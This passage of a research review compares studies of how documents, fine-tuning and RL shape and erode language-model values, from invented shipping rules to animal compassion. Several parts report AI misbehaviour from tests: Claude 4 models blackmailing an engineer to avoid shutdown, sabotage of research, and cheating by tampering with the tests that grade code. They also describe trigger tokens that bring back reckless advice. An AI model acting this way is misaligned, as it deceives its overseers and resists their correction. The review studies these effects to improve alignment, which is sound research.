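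Training on documents about more ordinary values held up somewhat better against conflicting examples. The researchers repeated another experiment by Li and colleagues, which uses documents and fine-tuning to discourage a model from taking harmful actions as an agent. A Qwen2.5 model trained with the documents scored 0.06 for misalignment when no examples conflicted with them and 0.31 when 2% did. Without the documents, it scored 0.65 at 2%. By 20%, the model trained with the documents had returned to the original assistant's level. The task, models and measure all differ from those in the shipping experiment, so the comparison is only weak evidence on whether familiar values are stronger.

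### The familiar motive against the invented one

The shipping experiment itself compares maximising profit, a motive common in pretraining text, with the Charter, an invented one that does not appear there. In GLM-4.5-Air, conflicting examples reduced the profit motive by 46 percentage points and the Charter by 77. The reductions were about 2.6 and 4.1 in natural log-odds, which allow for the different starting points. This is the result one would expect if pretraining protects familiar dispositions.

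Profit and Charter examples had similar effects on the control model. Profit examples multiplied its odds of choosing the cheapest crew over the Charter's by about 12, and Charter examples multiplied the opposite odds by about 13. This is evidence against the idea that 164 profit examples have more effect than 164 Charter examples because base models already lean towards profit.

Comparison with the control models also shows how much of the documents' effect remained. The next table, calculated from the published percentages, gives each midtrained model's odds of acting on its own motive divided by the odds for a control model with the same demonstrations. A value of 1 means the documents made no difference.

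| Model | Charter documents: no conflict → 2% conflict | Profit documents: no conflict → 2% conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19 → 2.9 | 12 → 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1 → 0.5 | 6.4 → 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.0 → 1.1 | 2.2 → 0.9 |

In GLM-4.5-Air, the profit documents kept almost all of their effect, while the Charter documents lost most of theirs. In the Gemma models, little of either effect remained. The apparent advantage of the familiar motive therefore comes mainly from one model, and nearly every figure in the table comes from one training run per condition. Testing a model on 3,000 choices measures that model precisely, but it doesn't show how much a second run would differ. The 0.5 for Gemma 27B would mean that Charter documents made the model less likely to follow the Charter than ordinary text did, which is probably chance. An earlier GLM-4.5-Air run with 20 million tokens of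 documents also showed almost no difference between the motives, with losses of about 3.4 for the Charter and 3.2 for profit.

Even if the difference is real, familiarity may not be the cause. The Charter has seven rules that a clerk must apply in order, and the profit motive has one. A model under conflicting pressure might keep the motive that is easier to act on. It isn't obvious which is easier, because finding the cheapest crew takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas the Charter mostly requires comparing numbers. A fairer test would compare the profit motive with an invented rule that takes the same arithmetic, such as choosing the crew whose total price is closest to a given number.

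The Charter is also only partly new. Giving work to whoever has had the least of it is an ordinary idea of fairness. The researchers acknowledge that they drew loosely on egalitarian principles and could not fully separate their invented world from what the models already knew. The Charter is best described as a new combination of familiar ideas about qualifications, taking turns and seniority, which together form a procedure that nobody in the pretraining text follows.

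### Rules that were described but never demonstrated

If the Charter documents had given the model a complete character, demonstrating part of that character's behaviour should bring out the rest. The researchers tested this with two held-out rules, the limit of three voyages a week and the tie-break on deferrals. The documents covered both rules, but neither ever decided the answer in the last stage of fine-tuning. Every demonstration in this test favoured the Charter.

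The Charter and control models both learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On dockets that depended on a rule held out of fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the Charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents therefore improved choices on held-out rules, but by much less than the selection account would suggest. That account would suggest a larger effect because the documents repeatedly describe clerks whose whole purpose is to apply the Charter exactly, and a clerk who follows five of its rules and ignores two does not fit that description.

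Fine-tuning may have worked against the held-out rules without contradicting them. In the docket with Kest, every crew has made fewer than three voyages that week and has exactly one deferral. A model can get thousands of such dockets right without using either number, so it may learn to ignore both. The training would then weaken the habit of checking those columns, even though it provides no evidence against the rule as a principle. To separate the habit from the principle, the demonstrations could include some dockets in which the numbers vary and the clerk writes them down before choosing, although they still don't change the answer.

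The researchers also removed from the documents all worked cases in which a held-out rule decided the outcome, and added the same amount of general description in their place. This reduced the gain on held-out rules "by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma 27B. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether these are the shares lost or the shares kept.

In an experiment on Gemma 12B, researchers removed the worked cases for all seven rules from the documents, then used demonstrations that fitted both motives. The model followed the Charter 65% of the time with worked cases and 37% without them, compared with 22% for the control. About two thirds of the effect therefore depended on worked cases, which are close to demonstrations in another format. The cases may have made the model more inclined to follow the Charter, or they may just have taught it how to apply a complicated procedure.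 For a developer trying to teach values, writing that an assistant is honest under pressure may have much less effect than writing stories in which it faces a particular pressure and stays honest.

### Reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations

All these results come from SFT. The researchers also tried RL in place of the demonstrations. The model assigned crews itself and received a reward for correct choices on dockets where both motives agree. This required a model that could already reason, so they midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B and added the resulting parameter changes to the public assistant version, a procedure they call grafting.

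When the model answered without reasoning first, RL almost erased the effect of the documents. The Charter model followed the Charter only 8 percentage points more often than the control did, and both chose the cheapest crew more than half the time. With SFT on the same kind of dockets, the documents had made a clear difference, though a smaller one than in the other models. When the model could reason before answering, the Charter documents had a moderate effect before RL, and 256 steps of RL reduced it slightly.

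In its reasoning, the Charter model often used the Charter's criteria to narrow down the crews, sometimes in the exact words of the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. In either case, the information was still in the model, but RL had not made the model base its choice on it.

One possible reason is that RL rewards whichever method gets the right answer most often. The two motives always lead to the same answer on these dockets, so a model that occasionally makes mistakes applying the Charter gets less reward than one that compares prices reliably. RL would then favour the price comparison even without evidence about what kind of clerk the model is supposed to be. The researchers did not test this, but they could by adjusting the dockets until the model carries out both procedures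 equally accurately before RL begins.

### Python 4

The second invented setting was a programming language called Python 4. Documents described its history and unusual rules, and fine-tuning examples then demonstrated four of the rules: every line ends with two semicolons, functions cannot return values, programmers must reserve memory by hand, and lists are numbered from 1. Four other rules appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples: the @ sign can multiply matrices, a negative index leaves an item out of a list, words such as AND must be in capitals, and large numbers need underscores, as in 12_345.

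The researchers then gave the models short problems that each tested one rule. The table shows how often the midtrained models used the rules before fine-tuning, after 256 examples and after 1,024.

| Model | Demonstrated rules | Held-out rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 81% → 83% | 48% → 25% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 91% → 88% | 60% → 59% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 90% → 91% | 75% → 68% → 50% |

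Without the documents, the models almost never used the held-out rules, so they had learned these rules in midtraining. But the more the models practised the other half of the language, the less they used the held-out rules. Demonstrating some rules suppressed the others here, whereas in the shipping experiment it had only failed to bring the others out fully.

The decline may simply reflect the style of the training examples. The researchers chose solutions that contained none of the held-out features, and a model that copies this style will stop using those features even if it still knows the rules. After fine-tuning, the models solved more of the larger problems whose reference solutions used held-out features, but mostly through workarounds, such as multiplying matrices with nested loops instead of the @ operator.

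The two groups of rules also differ in how strict they are. Leaving out the semicolons or returning a value causes an error. Among the held-out rules, writing "and" in lowercase or leaving out the underscores causes only a warning, and the @ sign is optional. The held-out rules are therefore closer to good style than to requirements. This cannot explain why their use fell, since they were just as optional before fine-tuning, but it may explain why it fell so easily. The decline wasn't uniform. In GLM-4.5-Air, the use of underscores fell from 57% to 48% and then rose to 63%.

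RL gave a different result here. After a short round of SFT, the researchers trained a grafted version of Gemma 4 31B with RL, letting it reason and run its programs. Its use of held-out rules leveled off at about 20%, while its use of demonstrated rules rose above 70%. The grafted model had used almost none of the rules at the start, so its use of them could hardly have fallen.

Python 4 tests knowledge and habits more than values, because a model has no reason to care about semicolons. It is still a useful warning for alignment training. If developers describe ten principles and demonstrate only six, they may unintentionally weaken the other four, even if none of the examples violates them.

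### A word with no earlier meaning

Invented rules still need a name, and ordinary words have associations. "Charter" suggests a solemn document that people ought to obey, which may have helped the model learn that clerks follow it. Researchers can avoid some of these associations with a neologism, a new token added to the model's vocabulary after pretraining. The base model has never encountered the token, so its meaning has to come from later training.

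O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used such a token to limit emergent misalignment. Their documents described a special training mode, named after the new token, in which AI systems behave badly on purpose so that researchers can study them. Outside this mode, the AIs in the documents behave well. The team midtrained a model on these documents and ran SFT on ordinary conversations. They then fine-tuned it on reckless medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt of every conversation, and tested it without the token.

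In a model with 120 billion parameters, the documents reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 0.49 to 0.21 on the trained topics and from 0.41 to 0.17 on other tests. The comparison model had the same system prompts, so their wording can't explain the difference, but its vocabulary split the mode's name into ordinary tokens and it had no documents explaining the mode. When the researchers put the token back into the prompt, misalignment rose to about the comparison model's level. The model had learned to give reckless advice, but mostly did so only when the token was present.

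The token's meaning explains only part of the drop in misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote documents in which the mode makes an AI relate everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or has no effect. These documents also reduced misalignment, by about 9 percentage points on the trained topics and 13 on other topics, compared with 28 and 24 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. Fine-tuning under any unusual and consistent prompt may tie what the model learns to that prompt.

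The result varied with model size. The method had no consistent effect on the 30-billion-parameter model. On the 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on the other tests but not notably on the trained topics, and documents about harmless behaviour worked about as well as those about unsafe behaviour. The researchers had tuned their settings on the 120-billion-parameter model, so better settings might help at the other sizes. More text did not reliably help, since misalignment was lowest with about 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion. As in the shipping experiment, documents that only described the behaviour had some effect, but documents that showed it worked better.

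RL did not weaken this learned association as it had weakened the Charter. When the researchers rewarded the model only for dangerous advice, with the token in the prompt, the documents that covered several kinds of unsafe behaviour kept misalignment near zero in every run when the token was absent. However, the tasks are very different. The token was present throughout this RL, so the model could associate the rewarded behaviour with it, whereas the shipping dockets offered no such cue.

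The effect of the new word also extended to related English words. When O'Brien and colleagues told the fine-tuned model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode", its misalignment on the trained topics rose from 0.21 to 0.51. "Simulation mode" raised it to 0.43 and "sandbox mode" to 0.38. None of these prompts had this effect before the training on reckless advice. The documents had avoided the English word "quarantine", so the model had probably linked the new token to familiar words with a similar meaning.

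A new token may already have a meaning before training. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, and developers have to choose the starting values for a new one. In one control in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) gave a new token the numbers of the word "thing" and fine-tuned models on harmful examples with that token as the prompt. In two of their three models, typing "thing" then brought out the harmful behaviour almost as strongly as the token itself. They also tried random starting values, and in one model the letter "z" alone brought the behaviour back.

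Africa and Holmes largely prevented this by first training the token to stand for the harmful trait, with the rest of the model frozen, and then using it in fine-tuning. When fine-tuning used an ordinary English label instead, typing that label made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in the tests where a comparison was possible. When it used the trained token, typing the same English words made at most 8% of answers misaligned. But English words triggered the behaviour more easily again when the token was given the starting values of the word "dangerous". An experimenter who wants a neutral name should therefore try several starting values and test whether ordinary words produce the same behaviour.

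Invented words are useful in a test of selection mainly because researchers can swap their meanings. They could introduce two new tokens as names for two kinds of assistant, and train one copy of a model on documents in which the first kind follows one rule and the second kind another. They would train a second copy on the same documents with the names swapped. If the same fine-tuning under the first name then brings out different rules in the two copies, the documents must have caused the difference, because the name had no earlier meaning that could favour either rule.

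But such a word controls only for the meaning of the name. The reckless advice in the 120-billion-parameter experiment was familiar from pretraining, and so were the harmless habits the researchers wanted to keep, such as answering in German or in the style of Shakespeare. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that post-training may only have had to select these styles. The shipping experiment has the opposite limitation, because it describes new rules in the familiar vocabulary of charters, clerks and registries. Attaching the Charter's rules to a new token, and never calling them a charter, would remove at least that source of prior meaning.

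## Which dispositions survive further training

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that the models that had learned the Charter mostly stopped following it when 2% of their demonstrations favoured profit. Those conflicting demonstrations came in the same stage of training that had brought the motive out. Developers also need to know what happens when later training is about something else, for example when a company fine-tunes a finished assistant on its customer emails. Researchers can imitate this with washout training, in which they train the model further on other material and measure how much of an earlier disposition survives.

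### Why durability might separate the accounts

Suppose an assistant has learned to refuse to write the café owner's fake review, and a company then trains it on chemistry papers. If the selection account is right, the refusal comes from a representation of an honest professional that the model learned from novels, news reports and advice columns. The model also uses this representation to predict how people behave in all kinds of text, so it should be hard to dislodge. Chemistry papers also contain no evidence that the Assistant has become dishonest. If the construction account is right, the refusal depends on changes that post-training made for a small set of situations. The model doesn't need those changes to predict chemistry papers, so further training could overwrite them without making it worse at chemistry.

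Familiarity protects the model's knowledge of the character, but not the weight that post-training gave it. In the earlier example, post-training raised the honest professional's weight from 25% to 90%. If later training pulls the model back towards its pretrained state, that weight falls back towards 25%. The model still represents honest professionals well, but it refuses far less often. So if training selects values, we can predict recovery more firmly than survival. A few examples should be enough to restore a familiar disposition, whereas the model would have to relearn a newly built one.

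How well a disposition survives also depends on factors unrelated to its origin. An initially stronger disposition can lose more before anyone notices. One that a model learned from fifty million tokens of varied documents may outlast one it learned from a few hundred short answers. Later training that rewards the opposite behaviour will weaken a disposition more than training on an unrelated subject. Experimenters comparing a familiar disposition with a new one have to equalise all of these factors.

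### Measuring what survives

Suppose washout training lowers a familiar disposition from 90% to 70% and a new one from 60% to 30%. In percentage points, the familiar disposition looks more durable, because it lost 20 points and the new one lost 30. But it is much harder to move a rate that is already near 0% or 100%, and log-odds correct for this:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, the familiar disposition lost 1.35 and the new one lost nearly as much, 1.25.

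Log-odds don't help if the test is too easy. One model might behave well 99% of the time and another 99.9%, and a test with 100 questions would barely distinguish them. If later training lowers the log-odds of both by 3, the first falls to 83% and the second only to 98%. Researchers might conclude that the second disposition was more durable, when it had just started out stronger. It is therefore better to match dispositions on difficult choices, where neither rate is close to 100%.

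An average score can also hide how easily further training would change a model. Two models can both score 50%, one because it is unsure about every question and the other because it is certain of the good answer to half the questions and the bad answer to the rest. The first is easy to change and the second is not, although the log-odds of their averages are identical. Calculating log-odds separately for each question distinguishes them.

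Researchers also need a control model that never learned the disposition but receives the same later training. The advantage of the trained model is then the difference between the two in log-odds, and the share that survives is

share kept = advantage after washout / advantage before washout

This share can fall to zero in two ways. If the trained model falls from 90% to 50% and the control stays at 50%, the trained model has lost the disposition. If the trained model stays at 90% and the control rises to 90%, the trained model has kept the disposition and the later training has taught it to the control. Studies that report only the gap between the two models can't distinguish these cases.

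### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it from the theory of data compression.

Training a model to predict a dataset is equivalent to training it to compress that dataset, because an ideal code uses fewer bits for more likely replies. But a model has limited capacity, which it must divide among everything it learns. Ji and colleagues consider three datasets: a very large one for pretraining, D₁, a much smaller one for alignment, D₂, and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning, D₃. They assume that each dataset influences the model in proportion to its size.

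Under these and some other assumptions, they prove that compression gets worse on both earlier datasets as D₃ grows, but much faster on the alignment data:

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × rate of loss on D₁

If a model is trained on 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, further training worsens its fit to the alignment text roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weak spring, which represents the alignment text, stretches much further.

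The theorem treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, but real training happens in sequence. If each dataset's influence were proportional to its size, as the theorem assumes, alignment would be nearly impossible. Suppose the pretraining text favours refusal 5% of the time and the alignment text 95% of the time, and there is 1,000 times as much pretraining text. A model that weighted the two by size would refuse about 5.1% of the time. Actual models change a great deal after a little fine-tuning, so recent data must count for far more than their share. The argument gives a reason to expect some pull towards pretraining, but not a reliable estimate of its strength.

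Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and vice versa. Training loss was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier one's answers, for every model and dataset they tried. For the smaller Llama 2 model trained on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the third version was trained on the first version's answers and 0.235 in the other direction. Some other differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also use different texts, so part of the difference may come from one set of answers being easier to predict.

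In the second test, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same thing happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The choice of measurement scale can't explain why these models ended up less safe, because a model that is less safe in percentages is also less safe in log-odds. Performance fell more steeply at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining, and then the decline slowed.

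Ji and colleagues interpret the fast fall as a return to the pretrained state and the slow phase as resistance to leaving it. But the unsafe replies also taught the model to be unsafe, and learning usually slows as a model's behavior gets close to its training examples. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the new data.

Elasticity is also weaker evidence for selection than it seems. The theorem depends on how much text a model learned from, whether or not that text described a coherent character. An invented rule that filled a large part of the pretraining data would therefore resist further training, while a familiar character whose weight rose only during alignment could lose its dominance with little resistance.

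### Drift in both directions

In May 2026, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analysed the same behaviour step by step. If p is the probability that a model gives an aligned reply, their result for supervised fine-tuning has roughly this form:

change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (rebound + drive)

The drive is the pull of the new training data, and it is positive if the data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its misaligned ones. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%, so the same drive moves a rate of 50% almost three times as far as a rate of 90%. Log-odds remove this factor, which is another reason to use them.

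The rebound depends on the model's own replies. In the simplest case,

rebound = −p C₊ + (1 − p) C₋

C₊ measures how narrow the aligned replies are, and C₋ measures the same for the misaligned ones. Each is 1 if all the replies of that kind continue with the same token, and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten tokens. If p is 90% and the misaligned replies are spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound is −0.89 for a model with a single stock refusal, but only −0.08 for one with ten equally common ways of refusing. A model that has learned to be safe by repeating one sentence should therefore lose its safety much more easily than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

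Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from a fixed template to replies in many styles, and then trained them further. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even in comparisons that started from the same safety rate. This also happened when the later training used the Alpaca instructions, which are unrelated to safety. However, the researchers had already used Alpaca to teach their base models to follow instructions, so this training repeated an earlier stage. It is not surprising that the models moved back towards their behaviour after that stage.

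The formula has no term for pretraining. The rebound pushes against whatever the model currently does most, whether that is aligned or misaligned. When the researchers trained models to be broadly misaligned and then gave them benign examples, the misalignment disappeared within a few steps. If a model trains on a large sample of its own replies, the rebound and the drive cancel, so on average the model doesn't change. A fast reversal is therefore weak evidence that the earlier disposition came from pretraining or that the later one was new.

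A third stage of training gave the most useful result. The researchers first trained models towards a behaviour for different lengths of time, then trained them away from it until they scored about the same as before the first stage. Finally, they taught them the original behaviour again. The longer the first stage, the faster the models relearned the behaviour, although all of them had scored about the same when the third stage began. This held for safety, misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews.

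If a disposition comes back after a few examples, the model has some trace of it, but ordinary fine-tuning can leave such a trace just as pretraining can. To attribute quick recovery to pretraining, an experimenter would have to show that a disposition familiar from pretraining returns faster than a new one that had the same amount of fine-tuning.

### Compassion for animals

Concern for animals is a good value for a washout test because ordinary alignment training rarely covers it. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wrote roughly 2,500 documents in which AI systems or experts take animal welfare into account. Most were in the style of institutional reports, and none stated outright that one ought to care about animals. A second dataset taught similar content through questions and compassionate answers. The researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter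 Llama assistant on each dataset.

Their test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning, and a language model judges the answers on up to 13 points, such as whether they suggest less harmful alternatives. The researchers then trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The last column of the table gives the gap in log-odds, calculated from the published scores.

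| Later ordinary examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 1.59 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.02 |

The documents gave a large advantage at first, but it had practically disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples. The two datasets had similar numbers of examples, but training on whole documents covered about 5.12 million relevant tokens, while training on the assistant's short answers covered about 0.19 million. The documents' initial advantage therefore came with 27 times as much training material, as well as a different format.

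The gap closed partly because the second model's score rose by 11 points during training that never mentioned animals. This may be because training on ordinary instructions teaches a model to give fuller answers. Both models had trained on compassionate material, so this comparison doesn't show whether either ended up more compassionate than an ordinary assistant.

The paper describes its results inconsistently. The abstract reports that the advantage disappears after 5,000 samples, but the list of contributions describes increases in compassion that "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning". The scores in the table support the abstract. The other statement may refer to a separate comparison, in which a model trained on the animal documents was more compassionate towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and remained so after ordinary fine-tuning. That is evidence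 of durability, but it comes from a 15-question test of a different kind of compassion.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that the dispositions in Alignment Pretraining survived ordinary fine-tuning much better than theirs did. They suggest that the order of training might explain this, because they added their documents to a finished assistant, while the other team started from base models. But one of their experiments also started from a base model, and supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced that model's compassion too. The amount of text is at least as plausible an explanation. Even the models in Alignment Pretraining that received their documents last had about 500 million tokens of them, roughly 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

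*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, shows how much depends on the later training. The starting model had trained on animal-compassion documents and scored 60.2% on 30 English questions. After further training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, it scored 35.7%. After training on 5,000 coding examples instead, it scored 65.2%, not significantly different from its starting score. Neither dataset was about animals, so both would normally count as unrelated.

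In one example from Seawell and colleagues, a farmer asks what to do about several hundred wild horses. The version trained on helpfulness explained how to cull them and what it would cost per head. The version trained on code also listed culling, but it mentioned the ethical difficulties and offered fertility control and relocation as alternatives. The researchers think helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve advising people and making judgements, whereas coding relies on other parts of the network. They didn't measure this inside the model.

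The helpfulness data may also have made the model worse in general. The test includes control questions about things that can't suffer, where extra concern would be a mistake, and the score on these fell from 56% to 22%. The helpfulness dataset has known quality problems, and a model that learns to give brief practical answers will mention fewer moral considerations whatever its values. Every version in the study had trained on the compassion documents, so there was no control to show how much helpfulness training lowers an ordinary model's score.

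RL lowered the score more, to 15.4% with helpfulness training and 30.3% with coding, after only 1,500 examples. This conflicts with the group's earlier study, in which RL for helpfulness did not reduce compassion, even though both studies scored replies with an OpenAssistant reward model. The inconsistency makes it hard to generalize about RL.

### Documents about Claude and Gemini

The most encouraging evidence on durability comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered conversations, whereas in the test the model reads emails and acts on its own. They argue that without training for that situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic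 stories.

In one experiment, researchers trained base models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations in the ordinary way. The largest version of this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, a change of about 2.1 in log-odds. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described everyday difficult conversations in which a character stays calm or sets boundaries.

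Kutasov and colleagues tested durability by training four versions of a smaller model with RL, three with the constitution documents and one without. The versions with documents kept their advantage, and alignment improved further during the training. But the RL tasks targeted harmlessness, so they rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described. The experiment shows that the documents and later training work well together, but not that the disposition would survive training that ignored or opposed it. The researchers don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if RL rewarded cheating.

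The type of example mattered as well as the subject. Supervised training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a temptation similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts. The selection account explains this naturally, because good advice is evidence about the adviser's character. But explanations may simply teach a model to reason through such cases.

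Two further results suggest that the good character was attached to the name Claude. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI another name, although it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. This difference persisted when fine-tuning included good answers in line with the constitution, and it remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model has not fully adopted the Claude persona. Under the selection account, another name may bring back other AI characters from the pretraining text, while under the construction account, post-training may have built habits that depend on the name. Either way, a washout test that uses only one name could overestimate how much of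 a disposition is left.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment on cheating, Hu and colleagues trained a small Claude base model for three passes on either about 150 million tokens of documents saying that Claude cheats or 92 million saying that it never does. The first set raised the rate of cheating from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. Realistic post-training then removed most of the worst effects. The model no longer tampered with the tests that graded its code, and extra deception remained in only one variant, at 1.5% compared with 0.1%.

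Models trained on the documents about cheating still cheated slightly more after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be due to chance. The documents that said Claude never cheats still helped after RL for helpfulness and harmlessness, but not after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that RL preserves more because the model learns from its own replies, whereas supervised training makes it copy someone else's. In the shipping experiment, however, RL erased the effect of the documents and supervised demonstrations brought it out.

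A small additional experiment used models that had trained on the documents about cheating and then on supervised examples of helpfulness. These models hardly ever reasoned about how to get a high score. The researchers then put them, along with models that hadn't seen the documents, through RL that encouraged cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those that had seen the documents reasoned about rewards much more often. As in the work by Huang and colleagues, a disposition that had vanished from a model's behaviour affected what it learned next.

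Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash to have positive traits, first through documents about Gemini and then through conversations that demonstrated the traits. The conversations improved results on all four safety tests, which covered behaviors such as encouraging a user's delusions. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. Models learned to name the traits before they reliably showed them.

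The Gemini researchers also found it surprisingly hard to make the documents work. Early attempts often damaged the model's abilities, and they suspect that it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of one that had already learned to converse. The study is good evidence that a developer can install these traits. But because the researchers taught the traits in the last stage of training and mixed in ordinary conversations, the study doesn't test whether the traits would survive a later stage that didn't teach them.

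### Supporting, unrelated and opposing training

Much of the apparent disagreement among these results about whether documents have lasting effects comes from differences in whether the later training supported the disposition, opposed it or did not address it.

| Earlier disposition | Later training | Relation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution (Kutasov and colleagues) | RL for harmlessness | Supports | Advantage remains |
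| Compassion for animals (Seawell and colleagues) | Coding examples | Unrelated | No significant change |
| Compassion for animals (Brazilek and Tidmarsh) | Ordinary instructions | Unrelated in subject, similar in format | Advantage over the other dataset disappears |
| Compassion for animals (Seawell and colleagues) | Helpfulness examples | Unrelated in subject, similar in format | Large fall |
| Cheating by Claude (Hu and colleagues) | Training for good conduct | Opposes | Worst effects disappear, traces remain |
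| Safe replies (Ji and colleagues) | Unsafe replies | Opposes | Fast fall |

The similar format in the third and fourth rows may have caused the fall. Ordinary instructions contain thousands of answers to practical questions in which the assistant doesn't mention animals, and a model can learn from these to leave animals out, even without any statement that they don't matter. On the selection account, those answers are weak evidence that the Assistant doesn't think much about animals, while on the construction account they train a competing habit in the same situations. Both accounts can explain the fall, so it doesn't favour either.

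The classification doesn't explain every result. In OpenAI's experiment, the effects of documents about AI tended to fade during training on mathematics and coding tasks, even though those tasks were unrelated to most of the documents. In the other study, training on coding examples left the model's compassion for animals intact. The studies differed in model size and in the amount and kind of later training, any of which could account for the different results.

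None of these studies trained a familiar value and a new one to the same strength and then compared how well each survived further training. Honesty, harmlessness and compassion for animals are all common in pretraining text, so the studies compared how a value was taught or what training followed. The shipping experiment included an invented motive, which its largest model happened to learn about as strongly as the familiar one, but the experiment had no further training.

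The experiment that comes closest to matching models for starting strength involves skills. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small models from scratch on web text, then on text about music until the models stopped improving, and finally on text about chemistry. For some models, they had also mixed part or all of the music text into pretraining. All the models predicted the music text about equally well after the music stage, but those that had seen it in pretraining forgot less of it during the chemistry stage.

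This would be expected if early learning lasts longer, but the models with early exposure had also trained on more music text in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every model trained on each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or afterwards. Moving more of the text into pretraining again improved what the models retained, but it made them worse at music immediately after the music stage, so they were no longer equally good at music when further training began. Neither experiment matched both the models' starting strength and the amount of music data. Both experiments also measured how well models predict text, which may not behave like a value.

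Comparing how long a familiar value and a new one last would require matching more than their scores. Huang and colleagues showed that models with nearly identical scores can relearn a behaviour at very different speeds, depending on how long they trained on it earlier. Two values could both reach 70% on the same dilemmas after training on different numbers and varieties of examples. If the familiar value then lasted longer, the reason might be its pretraining, or it might be the number or variety of those examples.

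## Comparing the same value with and without pretraining support

Familiar and new values, such as profit and the Qalvori Charter, differ in content as well as in familiarity, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Researchers could vary familiarity alone by inventing a single value, including it in the pretraining text of some models but not others, and then giving every model identical post-training. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a value, but a study from December 2025 did something similar with mathematical reasoning.

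### A controlled experiment on reasoning

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on computer-generated arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had learned from. Every problem starts as a network of quantities that depend on one another, and its difficulty is measured by the number of operations needed to solve it. A template then turns the network into a story, so the same network can become a problem about animals in zoos or about teachers in schools. The researchers used separate problems for pretraining (10 billion tokens), midtraining and RL. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

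In one experiment, pretraining included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but the only school problems were the simplest ones, which had two operations. These school problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Every model then received the same RL on 200,000 problems, half of each kind. At 0% and 0.1%, the models did not learn to solve harder school problems during RL. At 1% and 10%, they did, even for problems with 20 operations, and the share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose by up to 60 percentage points.

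The same RL had very different effects depending on pretraining, as the selection account predicts. But no model had seen a long solution to a school problem in pretraining, so RL had none to select. It had to combine simple school problems with the longer reasoning that the models had learned from zoos. If a value worked like this, it would be a new combination of familiar concepts, which counts as construction. The failure at 0.1% may also depend on the amount of RL. In the game with the key and the hammer, most of the runs that had failed succeeded with a larger budget.

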